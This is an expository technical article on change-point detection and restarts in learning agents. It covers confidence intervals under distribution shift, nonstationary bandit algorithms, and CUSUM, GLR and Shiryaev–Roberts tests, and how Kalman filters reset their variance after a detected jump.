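# Change-point detection and restarts in learning agents

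## Why growing certainty becomes an error when the world changes

A change point is a time when the distribution generating a sequence of data changes. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether and when such changes have occurred. Some methods analyze a complete record, such as a century of river levels. Others work online, while the data are still arriving, and must raise an alarm soon after a change. Manufacturers use online tests for quality control, and network operators use them to spot intrusions. Learning agents, programs that estimate something from a stream of observations and act on the estimate, can also use them. In these agents, an alarm triggers a restart, in which the agent discards some or all of its past data and begins learning again.

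A learning agent needs such a device because of the way statistical certainty accumulates, and a small calculation is enough to show it.

### An interval that shrinks around the wrong number

Suppose an agent watches a stream of numbers between 0 and 1 and has to estimate their mean. The numbers might record whether each visitor to a website clicks on an advertisement, with 1 for a click and 0 for none. After n observations the natural estimate is the average so far. The average is rarely exact, so the agent attaches a confidence interval to it, a range that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For observations between 0 and 1, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the range as the average plus or minus a radius of

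√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The radius shrinks because independent errors partly cancel. The sum of n random errors grows only like √n, and dividing by n leaves an error of order 1/√n, so four times the data halves the radius. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, describe this rate as the best possible order; better intervals improve only the constant. They also point out that a formula of this kind holds for a sample size fixed in advance. An agent that consults its interval after every observation needs a somewhat wider version called a confidence sequence. This refinement doesn't affect the problem here, which is that the radius depends only on n and δ, so it shrinks as observations accumulate, whatever the data look like.

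Now put numbers in. The true mean is 0.6, δ is 0.05, and the agent has seen 10,000 observations. Ignore noise, so that the average is exactly 0.6. The radius is about 0.014. Then the mean drops to 0.4 and stays there, and the agent keeps all its data. After n observations in total the average is

(10,000 × 0.6 + (n − 10,000) × 0.4) / n = 0.4 + 2000/n,

so the error is 2000/n, while the radius is 1.358/√n. The interval excludes the true mean until 2000/n falls below 1.358/√n, which happens at about 2.17 million observations.

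| Total observations | Average | Radius | Interval | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.0136 | 0.586 to 0.614 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.500 | 0.0096 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.420 | 0.0043 | 0.416 to 0.424 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.402 | 0.0014 | 0.4006 to 0.4034 | 0.4 |
| 2,170,000 | 0.4009 | 0.0009 | 0.4000 to 0.4018 | 0.4 |

The estimate does recover, and an error of 0.02 after 100,000 observations would be tolerable for many purposes. But the stated certainty is badly wrong. The error at that point is nearly five times the radius of an interval that is supposed to miss the true value at most one time in twenty.

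The delay also depends on how much the agent had learned before the change. If a jump of size Δ comes after m observations, the interval contains the true value again once the total number of observations n reaches 2m²Δ²/ln(2/δ), which grows with the square of m. The same drop would have left the interval wrong until about the 217th observation if it had come after 100 observations, and until about the 21,700th if it had come after 1,000.

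Hoeffding's inequality still holds after the drop. For independent observations, it bounds the distance between the sample average and the average of the true means over the whole record, and the interval at 20,000 observations does contain the latter, 0.5. The mistake is to treat the interval as bounding the current mean, which is valid only while the distribution stays the same. If an agent discarded its first 10,000 observations at the moment of the drop, its interval would (noise aside) contain the current mean immediately, and its radius would return to 0.014 after another 10,000 observations.

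### When the agent also chooses what to observe

So far, the data have arrived regardless of what the agent does, but in a bandit problem they depend on its choices. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it picked. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) gives the example of a website choosing which advertisement to show. Each advertisement is an arm, a click is a reward, and click rates change with the season and users' interests.

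A popular family of bandit algorithms uses the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which adds the radius of each arm's confidence interval to its average reward so far and picks the arm with the largest total. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, an arm can be picked because its average is high or because its radius is wide, which happens when the agent has hardly tried it. Either is a good reason to try it again. The rule works very well when reward distributions never change.

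To judge an agent in a changing world, researchers use dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the arm that is best at that moment. Over T rounds it is

R = E[ Σₜ ( maxₖ μₖ,ₜ − μ_Aₜ,ₜ ) ],

where μₖ,ₜ is the mean reward of arm k in round t and Aₜ is the arm the agent picks. The benchmark moves with the world. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, stress that it is not the arm that is best on average over the whole run, which can be a poor choice for much of it. Regret that grows in proportion to T means that the agent never catches up: it goes on losing a fixed amount per round on average, however long it runs.

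One change is enough to produce that. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, use the term "belief inertia" for the way observations from before a change slow an algorithm's revision of its ranking of the arms. Their construction for UCB can be illustrated with two arms and 100,000 rounds. For the first 6,000 rounds both arms give zero reward, and the algorithm alternates between them until each has 3,000 trials, an average of 0 and a bonus of about 0.088. Then the reward per round rises to 1 for arm 1 and 0.09 for arm 2. The arms' upper confidence bounds are tied, so the algorithm picks arm 2 with probability one half. If it does, arm 2's average rises by more than its bonus shrinks, which puts its bound ahead. Arm 2's bound then stays above arm 1's, which remains at 0.088 even though arm 1's true reward is now 1. The agent therefore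 plays arm 2 for the remaining 94,000 rounds and loses 0.91 of reward in each.

Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, in general, a single change can make UCB lose more than 0.3(1 − 1/K)T, where K is the number of arms, once T is large enough. The simpler ε-greedy rule usually chooses the arm with the best average but chooses a random arm with a small probability ε. It can lose at least T/8, whatever the value of ε. If an arm gives a reward of 0 on its first B trials and 1 on every later trial, it needs B more trials before its average reaches one half, and random selection provides those trials slowly.

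These are worst cases that depend on noiseless rewards and a conveniently timed tie, and an ordinary stream would seldom be this bad. But in the example of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent was still receiving evidence against its estimate, whereas here a narrow interval around an outdated average stops the agent from collecting that evidence.

### Measuring change, and the forms it takes

The literature measures the amount of change in two ways. One is to count: N is the number of change points within the horizon T. This suits a piecewise-stationary world, one that stays constant between a limited number of abrupt changes. The other is the variation budget V, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, brought to bandits. In each round, take the largest movement in any arm's mean; V is an upper limit on the sum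 of these movements over the horizon:

Σₜ maxₖ |μₖ,ₜ₊₁ − μₖ,ₜ| ≤ V.

The drop from 0.6 to 0.4 is a single change, so N = 1, and its variation V is 0.2. If the same drop happens over 10,000 equal steps of 0.00002, V is still 0.2 but N is 10,000. Work on slow movement uses V because N is a poor measure of such gradual change.

Those two versions of the drop are examples of abrupt and gradual change. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates both with a sensor in a chemical plant. The readings change abruptly if someone replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration, and gradually if the sensor wears out. (Concept drift is change over time in the distribution of the data that a predictive model faces.) Change can also recur, as when public transport use switches between weekday and weekend patterns, an example from *Robust Stream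 Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026). Recurring change is difficult for any method that discards data, because Friday's observations are misleading on Saturday but useful again on Monday.

Terms vary somewhat between fields. Gama and colleagues use "gradual" only for a period in which the old and new patterns alternate, and call a steady slide "incremental". The finer distinctions matter less for an agent tracking a mean, and Komiyama and colleagues, like most of the bandit literature, use only two cases, abrupt and gradual. A single outlier is none of these kinds of change, and a good method has to ignore it.

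### Three responses, and what each must know

Every remedy has to balance what Besbes and colleagues describe as remembering and forgetting. An estimate based on few observations is noisy, but including more may bias it with old data. The remedies differ in what determines how much they forget.

Passive forgetting discounts or drops old data at a fixed rate, without testing for change. A sliding window keeps only the last τ observations, while discounting multiplies each past reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each round since. If the agent in the first example uses a window of 1,000, its interval excludes the truth for about 785 observations after the drop, compared with more than two million without the window. But the interval's radius never falls below 0.043, three times what the agent had reached without the window, even if nothing changes again.

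The right window depends on how often the world changes. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) quotes the standard setting for sliding-window UCB as τ = 2√(T ln T / N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of changes. Over 100,000 rounds, that gives a window of about 2,150 observations for one change and about 215 for a hundred. The window is hard to choose in practice. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) applies bandits to communication between processors in large computing jobs, where congestion or a neighboring job can turn a poor setting into the best one partway through. It notes that both the discount and the window have to match an unknown switching rate.

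Knowing the rate of change does not fully solve the problem of choosing a window length τ. Mendelson and Tadmor show that for every τ there is a problem with at most one change on which standard sliding-window UCB has regret of at least (1/20)(K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a cap proportional to T. Other algorithms keep regret on all such problems to roughly √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. A short window fails when nothing changes and two arms are nearly equally good, because the agent keeps forgetting which is better, while a long window makes the agent slow to adapt after the change. Garivier and Moulines had proved guarantees of order √T for the same algorithm, which are consistent with this result because they treat the gap between the arms as fixed while T grows.

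A cruder method is to restart on a schedule, erasing the agent's memory every B rounds regardless of the data. Besbes and colleagues construct a worst case that shows how to choose B. An adversary splits the horizon of T rounds into blocks of length B and in each block makes one randomly chosen arm better than the rest by ε. If ε is about 1/√B, no agent can reliably find the good arm before the block ends, so it loses about ε per round, or T/√B in total. The adversary uses about ε of variation per block, or T/B^(3/2) in total. Setting this equal to the variation budget V gives B of order (T/V)^(2/3) and an unavoidable regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), for a fixed number of arms K. Their algorithm Rexp3 restarts on a schedule set from T and V, and its regret is within a factor logarithmic in K of that limit.

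Setting the schedule therefore requires V, just as setting the window requires N or V. When V is known, the choice of mechanism hardly affects the rate. Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that UCB with periodic resets, a sliding window or discounting achieves the best possible order of worst-case regret. But an agent rarely knows V, because it depends on future changes.

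An agent that restarts on detection tries to adapt without knowing the number of changes in advance. It keeps all its data until a statistical test signals a change, then discards them. The usual tests are CUSUM, which accumulates evidence for a change until it crosses a threshold, and the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which checks every possible change time. Early bandit algorithms of this type still needed a good deal of prior information. Besson and colleagues report that two of the best known required both the number of changes and the size of the smallest one. Their own algorithm, built on the GLR test, requires neither.

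Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, with a method that wraps a detector around almost any bandit algorithm. It needs a horizon, a bound on the noise and a tolerated probability of error, but not the number, size or timing of the changes. Its guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the test to gather samples between them. The method thus replaces a setting that older methods required with an assumption about the environment. This is still progress, because nobody has to guess that setting before the agent starts, but nothing warns the user when the assumption fails.

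If the alarm came exactly when the world changed, the agent could use a long record to keep its interval narrow while the world was stable, then start afresh after the change. But the test uses the same noisy observations as the estimate, so its alarms can be false or late. A false alarm, raised when nothing has changed, makes the agent discard good data. During the detection delay, the period between a change and its alarm, the agent acts on an interval that is no longer valid. If the mean drifts slowly enough, it may move far before any test detects the change.

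## Statistical tests for a change: CUSUM and the generalized likelihood ratio

The time τ at which a detector raises an alarm is a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop after n observations can depend only on those observations.

A detector should have a long average run length γ, which is the expected value of τ when nothing ever changes, and a short detection delay τ − ν, where ν is the change point. Improving one worsens the other. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated normal data whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the detector fires 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

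A detector often raises a false alarm before its average run length has passed, because the waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. With an average run length of γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm on an unchanging stream is about 10% within the first 1,000 observations and 63% within the first 10,000.

### CUSUM: a sum that falls before the change and rises after it

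In the simplest case, the agent knows the distribution f₀ before the change and the distribution f₁ after it, but not when the change happens. The evidence for a change from an observation x is then its log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive when x is more probable under f₁. In the click example, where the mean drops from 0.6 to 0.4, a click contributes ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 and a non-click contributes +0.405.

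Before the drop, clicks outnumber non-clicks by three to two, so the running total falls by 0.081 per observation on average. After the drop the proportions reverse and it rises by 0.081. The same happens with any two distributions. The average rise after the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily data from f₁ can be told apart from f₀:

KL = E₁[ ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) ],

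where E₁ is the average over data from f₁. It is positive whenever f₁ and f₀ differ. Before the change, the average step is minus the divergence computed with f₀ and f₁ exchanged, which makes it negative.

A plain running total would be nearly useless, though. After 10,000 observations at the old click rate it stands near −811, and at 0.081 per observation it needs another 10,000 to climb back to zero. Old data delay the alarm just as they delayed the estimate. Page (1954), who was working on industrial inspection, solved this by measuring the total from its lowest point so far. That is the same as resetting the sum whenever it would become negative:

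Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)) ), with S₀ = 0,

and raising an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. This is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The low point of the running total is also the most likely time of the change, so Sₜ is the evidence for the best-fitting change time, and the agent has to store only one number to compute it.

Setting h = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) has an expected value of 1, so the product of the ratios after a reset has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ever reaching e^h. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h runs between resets on average, and each run lasts at least one observation.

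For γ = 10,000 this gives h = 9.21, or 23 more non-clicks than clicks since the last reset. An exact calculation gives an average delay of 105 observations if the sum is at zero when the click rate drops, and an average run length of about 168,000, so the guarantee is quite conservative. Lowering the threshold to 17 net non-clicks would shorten the delay to 75 and still leave an average run length of about 14,700.

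Page had no proof that CUSUM was the best possible procedure. Lorden (1971) proposed judging detectors by their expected delay at the worst possible change time, after the worst possible earlier data. The best detector is the one with the smallest such delay among all those with an average run length of at least γ. Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves this minimum in the limit of large γ. Moustakides (1986) then proved that it is exactly optimal for every γ, and *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) builds on that result. For CUSUM, the worst earlier data are those that leave the sum at zero, because a positive sum is already closer to the threshold. Both theorems assume independent observations and exact knowledge of f₀ and f₁.

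The Shiryaev–Roberts test needs the same knowledge. CUSUM uses the likelihood ratio for the single most likely change time, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the ratios for all possible change times:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) · f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ), with R₀ = 0.

The alarm comes when Rₜ reaches a threshold A. If nothing changes, the expected value of Rₜ is exactly t, so the expected value of R at the alarm equals the expected time of the alarm. Since R is at least A at the alarm, the average run length is also at least A. The test is very nearly optimal under Pollak's criterion, which is milder than Lorden's because it averages over the data before the change instead of taking the worst case.

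### How long detection takes

After a change the CUSUM sum gains KL per observation on average and has to climb to ln γ. Its delay is therefore approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / KL.

Lorden, and later Lai, proved that no detector can do better than this in the limit of large γ, as Xie and colleagues recount. For normal data with variance 1 and a shift of Δ in the mean, KL = Δ²/2. The table shows the law's values for γ = 10,000 and an estimate of the delay when the threshold is lowered until the average run length is actually 10,000.

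| Shift Δ | KL | Delay from the law | Delay when γ is exactly 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | about 600 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 | about 5,600 |

The two delay columns agree for a large shift but differ greatly for a small one. A detector with an average run length of 10,000 can't have a delay of 184,000, because it fires after 10,000 observations on average even if nothing changes. The law is a limit for large γ with the shift held fixed, and it is accurate only when γ × KL is much greater than 1. For a shift of 0.01, that product is 0.5. The figure of 184,000 is roughly the delay of a CUSUM with the guaranteed threshold h = ln 10,000, whose true average run length at this shift is about 200 million.

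The last column comes from a standard approximation that treats the sum as a continuous random motion:

γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/KL and delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h))/KL.

Solving the left-hand formula for h and substituting the result into the right-hand one gives the delay. When the steps are large, h has to include an allowance for how far the sum overshoots the threshold, but this allowance drops out of the relation between γ and the delay. At Δ = 0.01, an alarm at the lower threshold is very weak evidence that the mean has moved, because it comes after 5,600 observations if the mean has moved and after 10,000 if it hasn't.

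As long as the alarms are informative, the law correctly describes how the delay scales. A shift one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as long to detect, but raising the average run length γ from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles the delay. How an agent should choose γ depends on how much needless and late restarts harm it, which a later section covers.

### When the agent does not know what the change will look like

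A learning agent rarely knows f₁. Suppose the CUSUM above expects the click rate to drop to 0.4, but it drops to 0.5. Clicks and non-clicks are then equally common, so the sum has no upward drift, and the average wait rises from 105 observations to 552. If the rate drops only to 0.55, the sum still drifts downward and the average wait is about 5,300 observations. A rise to 0.8 makes the sum drift toward zero even faster than before the change, so an agent has to run two CUSUMs to detect both decreases and increases.

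Cao, Xie and colleagues (2017) describe the choice of the assumed new value as somewhat subjective in *Sequential change-point detection via online convex optimization*. A common approach is to design the test for the smallest change that matters. Unnikrishnan and colleagues show that this is justified under suitable conditions. If f₀ and f₁ are known only to lie in certain sets, the test with the best worst-case performance is then a CUSUM built for the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart.

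If the mean is at most 0 before the change and at least 0.5 after it, with variance 1, the CUSUM for 0 against 0.5 covers every case. When the new mean is 1, their bound implies a delay of about 25 observations for γ = 10,000, compared with 18 for a CUSUM that was set for a mean of 1 from the start. The extra delay is modest, but this approach requires the agent to specify the smallest change that matters.

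The Page–Hinkley test avoids specifying distributions at all. It keeps a running average x̄ₜ of everything so far and sums how far each observation exceeds it, minus a small tolerance c:

mₜ = Σᵢ ( xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − c ), summed over i ≤ t.

The test raises an alarm when mₜ has risen more than λ above its lowest earlier value. A mirror-image sum detects decreases. The test takes as little computation as CUSUM, but the user still has to choose c and λ. After a change, the running average moves toward the new mean, so each new observation adds less to the sum than the one before. This hardly matters when the average includes 10,000 observations from before the change, but with only 50, the average catches up quickly and the test may miss the change.

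### The GLR test: every possible change time, with both means estimated

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates whatever CUSUM has to be told. After n observations it considers every way of splitting the record into a first part of length s and a second part of length n − s. For each split it computes the average of each part, then asks how much better two separate means explain the data than a single mean does. For normal data with known variance σ², the answer simplifies to

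Gₙ = maxₛ [ s(n − s)/n ] · (μ̂_before − μ̂_after)² / (2σ²),

where μ̂_before and μ̂_after are the averages of the two parts. A large difference between the averages counts for more when both parts are long.

The formula also works for non-normal data that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance σ². Observations between 0 and 1 qualify with σ = 1/2. For such data, Besson and colleagues replace the squared difference with the KL divergence between two coin-flip distributions. The divergence is never smaller than the term it replaces, so the alarm can come earlier with the same threshold.

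The test raises an alarm when Gₙ reaches a threshold that rises slowly with n, because a longer record has more splits that could look like a change by chance. Besson and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, the probability that their test ever raises a false alarm on unchanging data is at most δ. Their simulations suggest that this threshold is stricter than necessary, and they recommend using ln(n^(3/2)/δ) in practice.

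The factor s(n − s)/n has an important consequence. It is always smaller than s and smaller than n − s, so the shorter part of the record limits the evidence. If an agent has seen only s observations before a change of size Δ, then, noise aside, Gₙ can never exceed sΔ²/(2σ²), however long the new regime lasts. Here is what that means for the drop from 0.6 to 0.4, with σ = 1/2, δ = 0.05, the recommended threshold and noise ignored:

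| Observations before the drop | Observations after the drop until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 216 |
| 1,000 | 206 |
| 300 | 336 |
| 150 | no alarm |

The delay is slightly longer after 10,000 observations than after 1,000 because the threshold has risen. With 150 earlier observations, the evidence levels off below 12 while the threshold passes 13 and keeps rising, so only a chance run of noise could set off the alarm.

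No test can remove this limit entirely. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that when the old distribution is unknown, a change after the first observation looks the same as no change. After every alarm, an agent that restarts therefore has a period in which it cannot yet detect the next change.

The GLR test also needs more computation and memory than CUSUM. The agent has to keep a cumulative total for every past time, and at observation n it has to check n − 1 splits, which adds up to about five billion checks over 100,000 observations. In more complicated models, where simple totals are not enough to recompute the estimates, the agent has to keep the data. Cao and colleagues describe the usual compromise of keeping only the last w observations and considering only change times among them. Besson and colleagues instead run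 the test at a subset of times and on a subset of splits. Skipping checks can only remove opportunities for a false alarm, so their guarantee still holds, and in their experiments the slightly longer delays had a negligible effect on regret.

### Controlling false alarms over a whole run

Any detector with a finite average run length will eventually give a false alarm. This is acceptable on a production line, where an inspector can check the machine and restart the chart, but it complicates the analysis of a bandit algorithm, where false and late alarms both add to regret. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) therefore uses two different measures. The first is the probability δ_F of any false alarm within the horizon T. The second is latency, the smallest number d such that, wherever the change point falls, the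 delay is at least d with probability at most δ_D.

A longer treatment by the same pair, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025), proves that latency has to grow at least in proportion to ln T, even for a detector that knows both distributions. A CUSUM achieves this rate if its threshold rises as

ln( ζ(r) n^r / δ_F ), with r > 1,

where ζ(r) is the sum of 1/j^r over all positive integers j. The rising threshold divides up the tolerated error. Evidence that starts accumulating at time j may cause a false alarm with probability at most δ_F/(ζ(r) j^r), and these allowances add up to δ_F however long the run lasts.

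For the GLR test with both means unknown, they prove that the latency is at most

8σ²mβ / (Δ²m − 8σ²β),

where m is the number of observations guaranteed to come before the change and β is the threshold at time T. (The theorem includes a second term, which matters only in unusual settings.) The denominator is positive only if m exceeds 8σ²β/Δ², so the requirement for earlier data reappears here, with a larger constant to allow for noise.

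The GLR test's latency guarantee depends heavily on what the agent knows about the means before and after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation, a horizon of 10,000 and error probabilities of 1%, the lower bound on latency is about 14 observations, though it strictly holds only as T grows. When the agent knows the old mean but not the new one, the GLR test's guaranteed latency is 141 observations. When it knows neither, the guarantee requires 596 observations before the change, and even with 9,000 the latency bound is 638.

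Huang and Veeravalli simulated this shift for horizons from 5,000 to 100,000, with 200,000 trials for each change point. The measured latencies grew in proportion to ln T, consistent with the theory, but were well below the bound for unknown means. Not knowing the old mean added more to the latency than not knowing the new one.

This difference is probably due to the threshold, which is about twice as high when both means are unknown. A shortage of earlier data does not explain it, since every run had at least 4,000 observations before the change.

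To limit computation, the simulations checked only the 700 or so most recent candidate change times. That window is long enough to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would need about 15,000 observations after the change to reach the same threshold, so the restricted test would miss it.

Huang and Veeravalli also analyze a generalized Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds the likelihood ratios for all splits, whereas GLR takes the largest. Its threshold is ln n higher than GLR's, and its guarantees have the same form. They do not simulate it, because the shortcut of skipping most splits does not work for a sum.

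### Confidence intervals that stop overlapping

An agent that already maintains a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the agent checks it, can treat any two intervals that don't overlap as evidence of a change. If the mean never changes, all the intervals contain it with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes a practical problem with keeping only the values common to all of an agent's intervals so far, which is that none may be left. It reports that Johari and colleagues (2017) respond by resetting the experiment and discarding the data, on the grounds that the old data no longer bear on the current value. This is a restart triggered by detection, although it arises from an estimation problem.

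Comparing an agent's current interval with earlier ones detects a change slowly, because the current interval still uses all the old data. In the example of a drop from 0.6 to 0.4, the simple Hoeffding intervals of the previous section separate about 1,500 observations after the drop. Shekhar and Ramdas fix this by adding a backward confidence sequence, built from the newest observation toward the oldest, and raising an alarm when it no longer overlaps the forward one. With the same simple intervals, the last 54 observations are enough. Valid confidence sequences are wider, so both true figures are higher. The average run length of their detector is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2.

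Reversing time usually requires independent data. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), by the same authors, drops the backward sequence and starts a new forward one at every observation. The method raises an alarm when no value lies in all of these sequences. Without a change, this can happen only if at least one sequence has missed the true value, which leads to an average run length of at least 1/α. The expected delay is at most about three times the number of new observations needed for the combined width of the old and new intervals to be smaller than the change. Here, too, the interval from before the change must already be narrow enough.

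In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) bring this line of work close to the classical delay law. For each distribution that might have held throughout, they accumulate evidence against it from every possible starting time, much as Shiryaev–Roberts does. They raise an alarm when the evidence against every such distribution is at least A. The average run length is at least A and, under technical conditions, the delay is about ln A / KL, even though the agent knows neither the pre-change nor the post-change distribution. The delay result requires the change to come after many more than ln A observations. The exact versions need as much computation as GLR, with a total that grows with the square of the number of observations.

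They also show that when both distributions are unknown, a detector with a small probability of ever raising a false alarm over an unlimited run has an infinite expected delay. This holds at least when each distribution can produce whatever data the other can. The data before the change may happen to look as if they came from the new distribution. The whole record then resembles an unchanging stream, on which the detector is designed never to raise an alarm. This is unlikely, but an infinite delay with any positive probability makes the average infinite, so the guarantees for such detectors hold with high probability and not on average.

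### Correlated data and misjudged noise

Most of these guarantees assume independent observations, and correlation can badly weaken them. Suppose that half of each observation's deviation from the mean carries over to the next, with fresh noise keeping the overall variance at 1. Runs of high or low values then last longer, and over long stretches the variance of a sum is three times what it would be for independent data. A CUSUM threshold of 9.21 then behaves roughly like one of 3.07. Because the average run length depends exponentially on the threshold, it falls by far more than a factor of three. For a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of 0.1, the continuous approximation gives a fall from about 2 million observations to about 10,500. An agent that restarts on each alarm would discard its data some 190 times as often, even though nothing had changed.

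A wrong noise bound does similar harm. The GLR statistic divides by σ², so if the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, pure noise produces values about four times as large as the threshold allows for. Clicks and other bounded rewards avoid this problem because their range gives a valid σ. Response times and financial returns have no natural limit, so a few extreme values may set off an alarm.

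An agent can handle correlated observations if it can model the correlation. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that replaces each likelihood with the likelihood of the new observation given all the earlier ones. This version remains optimal for large γ under regularity conditions. Similarly, *Partially-Observable Sequential Change-Point Detection for Autocorrelated Data via Upper Confidence Region* (2024) fits a model of normal behavior and monitors its prediction errors. If the model captures the correlation, the errors are close to independent and the usual thresholds apply. If the model captures only part of the correlation, some of the extra false alarms remain.

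## What a restart does to an agent's uncertainty

An alarm is evidence that an agent's data no longer come from a single distribution, but it doesn't specify what the agent should believe next. Two agents can get the same alarm from the same test and respond differently. The response determines how quickly the agent recovers from a real change and how much it loses when the alarm is false.

### How much to discard

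In a full restart, the agent deletes every observation and returns to the uncertainty it started with, so old data can't bias its estimates. But alarms come late, so some of the deleted observations already come from the new conditions. When the click rate drops from 0.6 to 0.4 after 10,000 observations, the GLR test raises its alarm about 216 observations later, and a full restart deletes those 216 along with the earlier 10,000.

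The agent can instead keep the data since the estimated change time. The GLR test already provides this estimate, which is the split where its statistic is largest. ADWIN, an adaptive-window algorithm that Komiyama and colleagues analyze, similarly drops the older part of its window when that part's average differs too much from the newer part's. In the click example, the agent would resume with 216 observations and a confidence radius of 0.092, while a full restart would leave it with no observations.

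The test picks the split that makes the two averages look most different, so the average of the retained data tends to exaggerate the change. After a false alarm, the retained data are usually a run of unusually high or low values, and the ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that selection. A small error in the estimated change time matters less. If the estimate is 20 observations too early, adding 20 old observations with a mean of 0.6 to the 216 new ones shifts the average by 0.017, well within the confidence radius.

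Bandit problems add a choice about which arms to restart. Besson and colleagues distinguish global restarts from local ones. When the test detects a change in one arm, a global restart deletes the history of all arms, while a local restart deletes only that arm's history. With ten arms and 1,000 observations of each, a global restart deletes 10,000 observations and a local restart deletes 1,000.

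A global restart discards nine records that are still accurate if only one advertisement's click rate has dropped, while a local restart leaves the agent comparing one fresh estimate with nine outdated ones if all ten rates have changed. Global restarts suit the industrial sensor data that Komiyama and colleagues study, because each arm is the correlation between a pair of sensors and these correlations tend to shift together.

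Another option is partial widening, in which the agent keeps its old estimate but trusts it less, for example by treating it as if it came from 25 observations instead of 10,000.

### Resetting the variance of an estimate

Engineers met this problem early in tracking and control, where the usual estimator is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate and its variance after every measurement. When the unknown quantity is constant, the filter reduces to recursive least squares. For a single constant measured with noise of variance 1, the updates are

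1/P_new = 1/P_old + 1

estimate_new = estimate_old + P_new × (measurement − estimate_old),

where P is the variance of the estimate. Each measurement adds 1 to 1/P, so 1/P is effectively the number of observations behind the estimate. After 10,000 observations P is 0.0001, and the next measurement moves the estimate by about a ten-thousandth of the discrepancy. If the constant then jumps, the agent needs another 10,000 observations to correct half of the error, noise aside. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, call this sluggish adaptation and survey the many remedies for it.

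P shrinks at the same pace whatever the data, like the radius of a confidence interval. Stalford (1981) notes the same property in *GLR Algorithms for Detecting and Estimating Abrupt Maneuvers in ASMD Scenarios*, a study of how a ship's defenses can track a missile that maneuvers suddenly. A filter that ignores a jump computes exactly the same covariance (variance extended to several quantities) as one that receives the jump's true time and size. Such a filter therefore can't widen its own uncertainty in response to surprising data, so the agent needs a separate test to do that.

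Covariance resetting is the crudest response. When the test signals a change, the agent replaces P with a larger value of its choice and keeps the same estimate. If it resets P to 1, the old estimate counts as a single observation. The next measurement then gets a weight of one half, so correcting half of the jump takes one observation instead of 10,000. After a false alarm, that same weight raises the estimate's standard error from 0.01 to 0.5, and the agent needs roughly 10,000 more observations to bring it back down.

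A test that estimates the size of the jump allows a more precise correction. Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, combined the Kalman filter with a GLR test for systems whose state jumps by an unknown amount at an unknown time. Chow (1976), in *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, explains that a jump leaves a characteristic pattern in the filter's prediction errors, and that the test searches for the time and size that best fit this pattern. Stalford, building on this work, estimates the error that the jump has left in the filter's estimate. The agent corrects the estimate by this amount and adds the correction's covariance to the filter's own.

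For the constant above, suppose the alarm comes 100 observations after the jump and the agent had no prior idea of the jump's size. The filter's variance is 1/10,100, or about 0.0001, and the correction's variance is 10,000/(100 × 10,100), or about 0.0099. Their sum is exactly 1/100, the variance of an average of 100 observations. The correction is therefore equivalent to deleting the observations from before the jump and keeping the rest. This calculation treats the time of the jump as known, and an agent that has to estimate it should be somewhat less certain.

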